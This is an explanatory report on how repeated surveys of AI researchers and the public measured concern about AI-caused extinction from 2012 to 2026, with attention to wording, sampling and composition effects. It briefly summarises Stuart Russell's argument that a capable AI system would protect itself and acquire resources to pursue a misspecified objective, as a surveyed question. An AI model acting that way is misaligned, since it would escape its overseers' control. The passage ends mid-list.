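# Did concern about AI extinction spread? What repeated surveys of researchers and the public show, 2012 to 2026

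## What repeated surveys can show about the size of a camp

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without power over its own future. Others find the idea far-fetched. Since 2012 researchers have surveyed specialists to learn how common each view is, and polling organisations have put related questions to the general public. The main series among specialists is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says one reason to ask is that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the public could take real comfort from that if it were true.

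Warnings of extinction can become more frequent because more people believe them, or because the people who already believed them are speaking more often and to larger audiences. Listeners cannot easily tell which has happened. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments in which people took a familiar opinion to be widespread, even when it was familiar only because one group member kept repeating it. The effect held even when participants knew that all the repetitions came from one speaker. Someone who sees the same few scientists on television every month will probably overestimate how many scientists agree with them.

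People who share a position on AI risk make up a camp. Surveying a sample of people can give an estimate of the camp's size, once an analyst has decided which answer counts as membership. It is harder to tell whether the camp has grown, because survey results can change for reasons unrelated to people's beliefs, and can stay the same while beliefs change.

### Holding a view, raising it, and holding it strongly

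Prevalence is the share of a population that expresses a view when asked about it. Salience is how readily people raise a concern unprompted and how high they rank it among others. Strength of belief is how likely an individual thinks the outcome is, or how worried they are about it.

The size of the camp, the salience of the issue, members' conviction and their media coverage can change separately. If the camp grew, a larger share of a comparable sample would express concern when asked the same question. If only salience grew, that share would stay the same while more people named AI when asked an open question about the world's problems. If existing members became more convinced, the camp would stay the same size but its members' answers would shift, say from "somewhat" to "very" concerned, or from a 10% chance to a 30% chance. If the same people only got more media coverage, none of these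 results would need to change.

Salience is harder to measure because answers depend on how the question is worded. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country today, a question George Gallup developed in the 1930s. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested how much the wording matters. In September 2009 they randomly gave about 900 American adults one of four versions. On the usual version, 1% named global warming or the environment. That rose to 7% when the question was about the world instead of the country, and to 14% when it was about the world in the future. When asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% named global warming or the environment, more than named anything else. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% on the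 usual version to 10% on this one.

This is a wording effect, a difference in answers caused by how the question is phrased. It matters for AI because extinction is also a danger to the whole world that lies mostly in the future. If only a tiny share of people name AI as the country's top problem today, that is weak evidence that people don't take the danger seriously.

Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, points out that answers to Gallup's question mix up how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going, and that each answer reflects only the person's top issue. A recession could therefore push AI down the list without anyone worrying about it less. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets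 of answers strikingly similar and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

### Who moved, and who was in the sample

Most of the surveys on AI risk are repeated cross-sections, which ask a fresh sample the same questions in each wave, or round. The results show net change but not who changed. A panel survey returns to the same people, so it can show which individuals changed their minds.

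A camp can stay about the same size while many people leave it and others join. Pew Research Center's *Voters rarely switch parties, but recent shifts further educational, racial divergence* (2020) followed 11,077 American registered voters through five interviews between September 2018 and July 2020. By the end, 9% of those who began as Republicans or leaned that way had moved to the Democrats, and 9% of the Democrats had moved the other way. As a share of all voters, 4% moved in one direction and 5% in the other, and about one in five changed position at some point. Surveys that drew a fresh sample each time would have shown almost no change. Some of the movement followed education. Among white voters without a college degree, Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to switch (12% against 6%), while among white college graduates Republicans were twice as likely to (8% against 4%).

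So a total can stay flat while a camp loses and gains members at the same rate. A total can also swing when hardly anyone changes their mind. Polls during the 2012 US presidential campaign showed big movements between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, especially around the first debate. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, used panel data to show that the make-up of the daily samples varied more in response to campaign events than voting intentions did. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) reports that fewer than 2% of respondents changed their preference in the final month, and that shifts in how many Democrats and Republicans chose to respond accounted for two-thirds of the apparent swings. YouGov notes that pollsters using independent samples cannot distinguish a change of mind from a change in who answered.

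Over longer periods, people enter and leave the population, so public opinion can change "because publics change", as Firebaugh (1992) observed in *Where does social change come from?* He separated the effect of this turnover from that of individuals changing their minds, using American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. He found that both contributed substantially, turnover steadily and individual change erratically. AI research is a young field that has grown quickly, so turnover could plausibly explain some of any change in researchers' opinions too.

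Panel surveys would settle much of this, but they cover a shorter time span, as Vaisey (2023) notes in *How common is opinion change*, and people drop out. Panel data on AI specialists also start late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) dates the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to November 2025. For earlier years, analysts have to rely on cross-sectional surveys.

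One tool needs nothing more than published percentages. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced it in 1955, and Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate it. Divide the respondents into groups. Call a group's share of the sample *s* and the proportion of the group that is concerned *r*, with a 1 or a 2 for the wave. Then, adding up over all groups (the Σ sign):

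Change in total = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2 + Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

The left-hand sum is the part of the change due to a different mix of groups, and the right-hand sum is the part due to changes in the answers within each group.

Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B are concerned. In one wave, A makes up 80% of respondents and B 20%, so the total is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46%. In the next wave, A makes up 40% and B 60%, so the total is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38%. Concern seems to have fallen by eight points, though nobody changed their mind. In the formula, the left-hand sum is −0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = −8 and the right-hand sum is zero, so the whole drop is a composition effect.

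A change in the mix of respondents can also hide a real rise. If concern rises by four points in both groups between the two waves, to 54% and 34%, the total with the 40/60 mix is 42%, still four points lower than at the start. The change in mix lowers the total by eight points, and the rise within the groups adds back only four. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the camp had shrunk, even though concern had risen in both groups.

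The method works only for groups that the organisers recorded in both waves. If the mix of respondents changes in a way they did not record, any effect on the results will look like a change of opinion. Even when opinion within a group does change, its members may not have changed their minds, since newcomers with different views may have replaced people who left.

### How large a change has to be

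Any two samples will differ somewhat by luck. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points when opinion is close to evenly split, which means that roughly 95 such samples in 100 would land within 3.1 points of the true figure. The margin on a change between two polls is larger, because luck enters twice. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for two independent samples:

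Margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here *p* is the proportion giving an answer in each poll and *n* is the number of respondents. If *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 1,000 in both polls, the margin of error on the difference is 4.4 points, so a rise from 48% to 52% would not be significant at the usual 95% level. Franklin gives the example of President George W. Bush, whose approval was 36% in one poll in January 2007 and 32% in another in February, with about 1,000 respondents each. The margin on the difference was 4.15 points, so the four-point drop was just short of significant.

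Detecting small changes takes very large samples. To confirm a one-point shift near 50%, a pollster would need about 19,200 people in each poll. The margin is narrower for rare answers (about 1.9 points if the figure is near 5%), which helps with open questions that few people answer with "AI". It is much wider for subgroups. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* puts the margin for a subgroup of 160 people at about 8 points, and the margin on a change between two such subgroups is about 11. A change smaller than the margin may still be real. A steady rise over many polls can be good evidence of a trend even when no two neighbouring polls differ by more than the margin, and Pew Research Center recommends looking for such trends.

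All of this assumes that chance alone determined who ended up in the sample. Many internet polls don't meet that assumption because the firms use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. Despite the name, a firm that picks different panel members each time is running repeated cross-sections, and YouGov says that most of its samples overlap very little. In one of the experiments by Yeager and colleagues, a firm invited 164,091 members of its pool and 3,486 took the survey, or 2.1%. The formula uses the number who answered but not the number invited, so it would give the same margin if 3,486 out of 4,000 had answered.

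If people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't, the result has non-response bias, which a larger sample will not remove. Question wording and the pollster's inability to reach some people add further error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* summarises a 2016 American Statistical Association study of 4,221 late-campaign polls, which found a historical margin of error of 6 to 7 points, compared with the 3 points pollsters typically state.

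Surveys that over-represent worried people can still measure trends if the bias stays constant, because most of the error cancels when an analyst subtracts one wave from the next. But if a burst of alarming news makes worried people more likely to respond, the error looks like a rise in concern. Experiments within one survey are less sensitive to who responds. Yeager and colleagues repeated their wording test on a random telephone sample and on the opt-in sample with 2.1% participation. The new wording raised the share naming global warming or the environment from 2% to 21% in the telephone sample and from 1% to 21% in the opt-in sample.

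### Median, mean and share above a threshold

Polls of the public mostly produce percentages of people. ESPAI asks people for probabilities, and somebody then has to boil thousands of probabilities down to a figure. The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number. The threshold share is the percentage of respondents who gave some chosen probability or more. Ten invented answers show how differently the three behave:

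| Answers to "how likely is extinction?" | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 20, 30 | 5% | 8.2% | 30% |
| The top two rise to 60 and 80 | 5% | 17.2% | 30% |
| One person goes from 8 to 10 | 5% | 8.4% | 40% |
| The middle two go from 5 to 8 | 8% | 8.8% | 30% |

In a sample of ten, two people who were already alarmed can double the mean by becoming more alarmed, while one person who moves by two points can add a tenth of the sample to the camp. The median changes only when the middle of the ranked answers does, so it is a poor guide to the size of any camp smaller than half the field. The share of researchers who answer 10% or more could rise from a tenth to two-fifths with the median still at 5%, provided that the new members of the camp had been answering 5% or a little above. Round numbers make this worse, because when many people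 answer exactly 5%, the median can stay there while many answers change, and then jump.

One advantage of the median is that it barely depends on how people express very small chances. Grace suspects that many people who answered 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Substituting those fractions would not change the median, and would hardly change the mean.

### The researcher series and the public polls

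ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, with waves in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its sampling frame, the list respondents are drawn from, consists of researchers who published at leading AI venues. Grace's team used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the first two waves and expanded to six venues in 2023, a change that can produce a composition effect. The questions have stayed almost identical. In the overall-impact question, respondents divide 100% among five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 the survey has also included a direct extinction question, on the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each respondent gets one of several versions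 of this question at random. One version, for instance, specifies that people prove unable to control AI systems, and another sets a limit of 100 years. Because the versions are assigned at random, AI Impacts can separate the effect of wording from differences between respondents.

The public polls are less consistent. Different organisations have asked whether people worry about AI ending humanity, how likely they think it is, and how the danger compares with others, some using random samples and others opt-in ones. Comparing the share who are "concerned" in one firm's poll with the share who call extinction "likely" in another's does not show a trend. Even one firm's results may not be comparable over time. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* records that until June 2025 respondents rated each issue separately and then chose among those they had rated equally important, whereas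 since then they have picked from a full list. The firm also renamed several options, changing "the economy" to "jobs and the economy", for example.

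## First measurements of researchers and the public, 2012 to 2018

In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie described a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie gave no exact figures for this question, so his poll can't serve as a baseline, but it suggests the worry was fairly common among specialists long before 2012.

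Müller and Bostrom, then philosophers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, recount Michie's poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) before presenting their own survey. Some people expected advanced AI to bring serious risks within decades, while others dismissed this as science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out how expert opinion was distributed.

### Four groups and one average

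A short online questionnaire sent to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013 defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" for events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but the questionnaire did not define the term.

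The average probability for the worst outcome was 18%. That figure combines four groups with very different answers:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Average for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
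| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

Conference attendees supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the other two, one of which was about the risks of general AI. They say that the attendees knew who was asking and that this affected the response rates. The invitation also said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so recipients could guess at least one organiser's leanings.

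Müller and Bostrom describe the gap in answers as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That description doesn't fit very well, since they also say the vast majority of attendees at the general-AI conferences did technical work. A simpler explanation is that people who travel to a conference on general AI take the prospect more seriously than people whose names come from a citation index or a membership list.

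The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many people from each group answered. Weighting each group's average by its number of answers gives 17%, one point below the published total, possibly because of rounding or skipped questions. If the Greek members and the most cited authors had supplied 115 of the answers and the conference attendees only 55, with everyone's opinion unchanged, the average would have been 12%. A second survey with that mix would have seemed to show concern falling by five points.

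The results may also be skewed by who declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether other sceptics had stayed away, the two philosophers running the survey picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the published comparison covers only when such machines would arrive, not how dangerous they would be.

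Some readers also mistook the 18%, an average probability, for a share of experts, as in Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015). The average would be 18% if 18 experts in 100 were certain of catastrophe and the other 82 ruled it out. It would also be 18% if all 100 thought there was an 18% chance, in which case arguably all of them saw a threat.

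Of the subsamples, the group of most cited authors has the best claim to represent AI researchers. The funder Coefficient Giving argues that the other early expert surveys mostly had too few AI scientists, too many enthusiasts for human-level AI, or no objective rule for choosing participants, and that only this group avoids all three problems. But the group gave only 29 answers, so a single respondent moving from 0% to 100% would raise its average by more than three percentage points.

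### The 2016 survey of machine learning authors

For the first ESPAI wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) tried to reach everyone who had published at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015. They contacted 1,634 authors in May and June 2016, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject or goals, which should have made it harder for people to opt in or out because of their views on AI risk. The survey took about 12 minutes, and one respondent in ten received $250.

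The 2016 survey kept the five-part format of the 2012–2013 survey but changed most of the content. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and consider how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They then said how probable they found each of five kinds of impact. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them came impacts that were good on balance, roughly neutral, or bad on balance.

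The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%. The other medians were 10% for "on balance bad", 20% for "neutral", 25% for "on balance good" and 20% for "extremely good". Each person's answers had to total 100%, but the medians add up to 80% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.

The median probability that machine learning researchers gave to catastrophe in 2016 was 5%, so a typical researcher neither expected it nor ruled it out. The mean was 9%, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter in a later report on American public opinion by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The mean was higher because some researchers gave much higher probabilities.

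The 2012–2013 and 2016 results cannot show whether concern rose or fell, because the surveys asked different people different questions. The 2016 average of 9% is half the earlier average of 18%, but it is close to the 8% for the most cited authors in the earlier survey and one and a half times the 6% for the Greek association's members. In the earlier survey, HLMI only had to match a typical human in most professions, while in ESPAI it had to beat human workers at every task and cost less. Respondents could reasonably see machines that powerful as more dangerous, or as more beneficial. The description of the worst outcome also changed, from an undefined philosophical term to a concrete example.

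Müller and Bostrom thought it would be interesting for someone to repeat their exact questionnaire later. ESPAI used a different questionnaire, so the series has to start in 2016.

### How good a baseline 2016 is

Grace and colleagues checked for non-response bias by collecting public information on respondents and on a random sample of 399 authors who hadn't responded. Respondents had been in the field for less time than non-respondents (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700, against 4,500). Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. The shares who had studied in Asia, Europe or North America were similar. The team considers the differences small and says the check rules out a large bias from the characteristics it measured, though not from others. The check couldn't compare opinions about AI risk, the characteristic that matters most here,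 because public information about researchers doesn't generally include them.

The sample also represented machine learning researchers, not AI researchers as a whole. The team notes that a wider range of AI and robotics experts, surveyed in 2017, predicted very similar dates for HLMI, but acknowledges that the groups could still differ on other subjects.

A third of respondents said they had given little (27%) or very little (6%) thought to when HLMI would be developed, while 31% said they had given it a lot and 8% a great deal. When people answer questions about the far future with so little preparation, their answers can change a lot between surveys without anyone giving up a settled view.

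Answers also depended on how questions were framed. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), one random part of the sample gave a median 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years. Another part, which first considered particular jobs and then all occupations, gave 0.01%, a thousandfold difference between logically close questions. The team did not test alternative wordings of the overall-impact question, so nobody knows how much different wording would have changed the 5% figure. Grace wrote that the figure deserved special note but "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities".

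The survey also asked about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argues that a highly capable system will pursue whatever objective people give it, that the objective may fail to capture what they value, and that the system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources to achieve its objective. Of the respondents, 70% thought this pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. But 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, so many researchers evidently accepted the argument without finding it urgent.

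The other question was about misunderstandings behind people's fears of AI. Of the 74 respondents who described the most important ones, 11 considered it a mistake to believe that AI will control humans or come into conflict with them, and 13 said people underestimate how far away general AI is.

Grace wrote for AI Impacts that it was hard to tell from public statements alone whether concern came from "a loud minority" or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg", and she took the survey results as confirming that support for the arguments about AI risk was widespread. That is a reasonable reading of how common the view was among respondents in 2016, but a single survey cannot show whether it had been less common in 2010.

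### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, came to a very different conclusion about expert opinion that year. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AI society AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. Fellows are researchers honoured by the society, usually for significant contributions over at least a decade. Eighty answered, or 41%, almost double the ESPAI rate. The only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

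Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so the 92.5% who had answered "more than 25 years" or "never" did not see a threat.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and co-author of the 2016 ESPAI, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni never asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. They argued that people can believe a danger is decades away and still want to prepare for it, as many do with climate change. They added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts consider superintelligence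 inevitable.

They are right about what Etzioni's survey asked. It measured only when respondents expected advanced AI to arrive, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites it among surveys on that subject. The 2016 ESPAI also shows that his inference does not hold. Its respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within about 45 years, yet their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%.

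Dafoe and Russell's own evidence is weaker than it sounds. They say that more than half of the most cited authors in the 2012–2013 survey saw a "substantial" chance of a bad outcome. The figure comes from 29 people. Dafoe and Russell count any probability of 15% or more as substantial and combine "on balance bad" with "extremely bad" outcomes, so a researcher who gave 15% to the first and 0% to the second would be included. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and welcomed the agreement that claims about risk need data, but he did not address the objection that his own data were about dates rather than risk.

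His survey did record doubt about whether superintelligence will ever arrive, which the overall-impact question leaves out. A quarter of the fellows thought it never would, and most people who believe that have little reason to fear it. ESPAI respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, however unlikely they thought it was. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that HLMI ever arrives, and a 25% chance that its impact is extremely bad if it does, would enter 25% in the survey, although her overall probability of catastrophe from HLMI is 0.2 × 25% = 5%. The ESPAI figure is therefore the probability of an extremely bad outcome given that HLMI exists. For anyone who doubts that HLMI is possible, this can differ greatly from the overall probability that AI turns out extremely badly.

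### The American public in 2018

Monmouth University polled Americans about AI in 2015, but Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey is easier to compare with ESPAI, which they had both worked on. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and narrowed them to a sample of 2,000 that resembled US adults in gender, age, race and education.

Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence for respondents as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They asked respondents to suppose that such machines "could be developed one day" and to choose the overall long-run impact they expected on humanity. GovAI reports that 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22% chose "on balance bad", so 34% expected harm, compared with about 26% who expected a good outcome. The full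 distribution, as listed by AI Impacts, appears below beside the researchers' answers.

| Outcome | Müller and Bostrom, all groups (mean probability) | ESPAI 2016 (median probability) | US public 2018 (share choosing it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| On balance good | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Neutral | 17% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 10% | 22% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 5% | 12% |
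| Don't know | not offered | not offered | 18% |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because researchers spread their probability over all five outcomes, while members of the public had to pick one. The figures of 12% and 5% therefore don't show that the public was more than twice as worried as researchers. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a good outcome, a 30% chance of a neutral one and a 10% chance of extinction would presumably tick "on balance good" in the public survey, which would not record their 10%, even though it is double the median in ESPAI. The 12% are people who thought "extremely bad" best described what they expected, which is a much stronger view than giving it some chance.

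Comparing the balance of opinion is safer. More Americans expected harm than benefit, while researchers put more probability on good outcomes than on bad ones. The definitions of HLMI differed here too, and the one given to the public required less capable machines.

The 12% figure has a sampling margin of about 1.4 points, so if another poll asked 2,000 people the same question and got a similar figure, a change of about two points would be just large enough to be statistically significant. This assumes a random sample, and there is some reason to doubt that the respondents closely matched the public. Of the 2,000 respondents, 735 said they had computer science or programming experience, which looks high for American adults, although some may have only dabbled. GovAI's *Executive summary* reports that 45% of people with such experience supported developing HLMI, compared with 23% of the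 rest, and supporters also tended to expect better outcomes. If the sample included too many people with this experience, the true share expecting the worst was probably a little above 12%.

### The missing question about extinction

Nobody had yet asked researchers directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Extinction appears in the full 2016 questionnaire only as an example of an "extremely bad" impact, and respondents could also count other outcomes, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. News stories that cite this survey for a 5% chance of extinction go beyond what respondents answered.

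These answers could overstate or understate the probability researchers gave to extinction from AI. If researchers also had other disasters in mind, their probability for extinction alone was lower than the one they entered. But the question covered only the impact of HLMI, so it excluded catastrophes caused by less capable systems before HLMI arrived. The question also had no time limit. It did not specify a cause either, so a researcher who feared that people would lose control of AI systems could give the same answer as one who feared that governments would use them to fight a war.

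The surveys measured salience even less well. The 2012–2013 survey, ESPAI and the 2018 public survey all listed a terrible outcome among the answers, so respondents never had to raise it themselves, and Etzioni's survey did not mention danger at all. The closest measure comes from ESPAI, in which 39% of researchers said they had thought a lot or a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. But researchers can think about timing without worrying, and the published 2016 results give no comparable figure for how often they had thought about the danger.

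## The researcher surveys of 2019 and 2022

Baobao Zhang's team asked researchers the overall-impact question again in 2019, and AI Impacts did so in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly for the first time. At about the same time, a separate team surveyed researchers who work on language and asked them to guess their colleagues' views.

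### A lower figure in 2019

In September 2019 Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (20%) responded. Respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median in 2016 had been 5%, so the typical researcher appeared to have become less worried.

Both figures are medians, and the question was worded the same way in both years. The mean also fell, from 9% in 2016 to 7% in 2019. Comparing the 2016 median with the 2019 mean would wrongly suggest a rise.

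The definition of HLMI had changed, though. Newly contacted researchers read that "human-level" machine intelligence exists when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. This is a less demanding definition than the one used in 2016, and researchers may well think a less capable machine is less likely to cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) calls the 2019 question "similar but non-identical" and says that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with ESPAI. The surrounding questions differed too, since the 2019 questionnaire also covered immigration and the ethics and governance of AI.

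The difference could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues converted each person's five probabilities into a score, from +2 for someone certain of an extremely good outcome to −2 for someone certain of an extremely bad one. The average was 0.59 in 2019 and 0.52 in 2016. If opinion had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8 times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100 for statistical significance. This test covers the balance of good and bad outcomes, not the worst outcome alone. But a few people's answers could also have caused the drop in the median for that outcome. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median can fall from 5% to 2% when the share answering 5% or more slips from just over half to just under half.

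There is weak evidence that the definition affected the answers. Of the 373 people who answered this question in 2019, about 300 were given the new definition, and they scored 0.63 on average. The rest had also taken part in 2016 and were given the old definition again, and they averaged 0.48. If the definition caused that gap, researchers given the old one in 2019 would have been slightly less optimistic than those surveyed in 2016, and the apparent fall in worry would disappear. But the gap could be due to chance, and people who agree to answer a second time may differ from newcomers in other ways.

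### The people who answered twice

To follow individuals over time, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had responded in 2016, and 84 (24%) replied. They describe a panel of 49, the people whose forecasts of HLMI's arrival they could match between the two years. For the overall-impact question, the panel has 68 people.

The average score of those 68 hardly changed, from 0.478 to 0.472, but the margin of error on the change is about 0.18 in either direction. Each percentage point of probability moved from "neutral" to "extremely bad" lowers the score by 0.02. The result is therefore consistent with an average rise of about nine percentage points in the probability given to the worst outcome, enough to double its 2016 mean, or with a similar fall.

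Individual researchers may also have changed their views while the average held steady, since opposite shifts cancel out. The score can stay the same even when concern about extinction grows, for example when someone moves twenty points out of "neutral" and adds ten each to "extremely bad" and "extremely good".

The 49 matched forecasts don't measure views on danger, but they show how unstable results from so few people are. The panel's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, and even that shift was not statistically significant. The panel also contained two groups, one whose forecasts moved later and one whose forecasts moved earlier. Among the 22 who estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, the median for 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who estimated how many years it would take to reach a given chance, the median for a 50% chance fell from 47 years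 to 40.

Suppose a panel of 49 researchers had been surveyed twice, and nine had begun giving extinction at least a 10% chance while two had stopped. The number giving it at least that chance would have grown by seven, or 14% of the panel. But if each of the 11 who changed had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6.5 times in 100. The result would not be statistically significant, even though a real change of that size among researchers would be important.

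The panel also underrepresented researchers from the 2016 sample who had studied in Asia as undergraduates. They made up 14% of those who answered again, compared with 29% of those who did not.

### The same median in 2022, but a higher mean

AI Impacts ran the second ESPAI wave from June to August 2022 and went back to the 2016 definition of HLMI. It randomly divided the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 between its own survey and one run by another team, and contacted about 4,271 people. It received 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17%.

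| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors contacted | 1,634 | 2,652 | about 4,271 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) | 738 (17%) |
| Median, extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Median, on balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| Median, neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Median, on balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median, extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean, extremely bad | 9% | 7% | 14% |

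The median probability given to the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. That rise is probably not due to chance. If the answers had a standard deviation of 20 points and 300 people answered in each wave, the margin of error on the change in the mean would be about three points.

AI Impacts also reports that 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome a chance of 10% or more, while 25% gave it no chance. The unchanged median of 5% therefore suggests more stability than there was. If another three respondents in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, just over half would have been at 10% or more and the median would have doubled.

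The half of the sample that gave at least 10% was much more worried than the median suggests. For the overall mean to reach 14%, their answers must have averaged between 23% and 29%.

Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, ordered every respondent's answers by pessimism and compared them with those from 2016. She thought the most notable change was a new block of very pessimistic answers at one end. If one respondent in ten had gone from 10% to 60%, that alone would account for the five-point rise in the mean. But extreme pessimists alone cannot explain why the median for "extremely good" halved, from 20% to 10%, because that requires answers near the middle of the sample to have changed too.

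Answers to other questions in the survey suggest a wider shift. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more or much more priority than it then had. By 2022 this had risen to 69%, and the share choosing "much more" had gone from 14% to 33%. Even if only 150 people had answered this question in each wave, the margin of error would be 11 points, well below the 20-point rise. Respondents were judging priority relative to the current level, so any increase in safety research after 2016 should have made them less likely to ask for more.

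Opinions also changed on Stuart Russell's argument about capable systems with badly specified objectives:

| Russell's problem | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 70% | 82% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% |

By 2022 fewer researchers thought the problem could wait, although forecasts of when HLMI would arrive had barely changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060 between the two surveys.

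### What else changed between the waves

Changes of wording are an unlikely explanation for the higher mean. The 2022 questionnaire gives the same definition of HLMI as in 2016 and repeats the overall-impact question and its five answers word for word. AI Impacts says that almost all the questions were identical and promised a list of the few that were not. The known changes are these:

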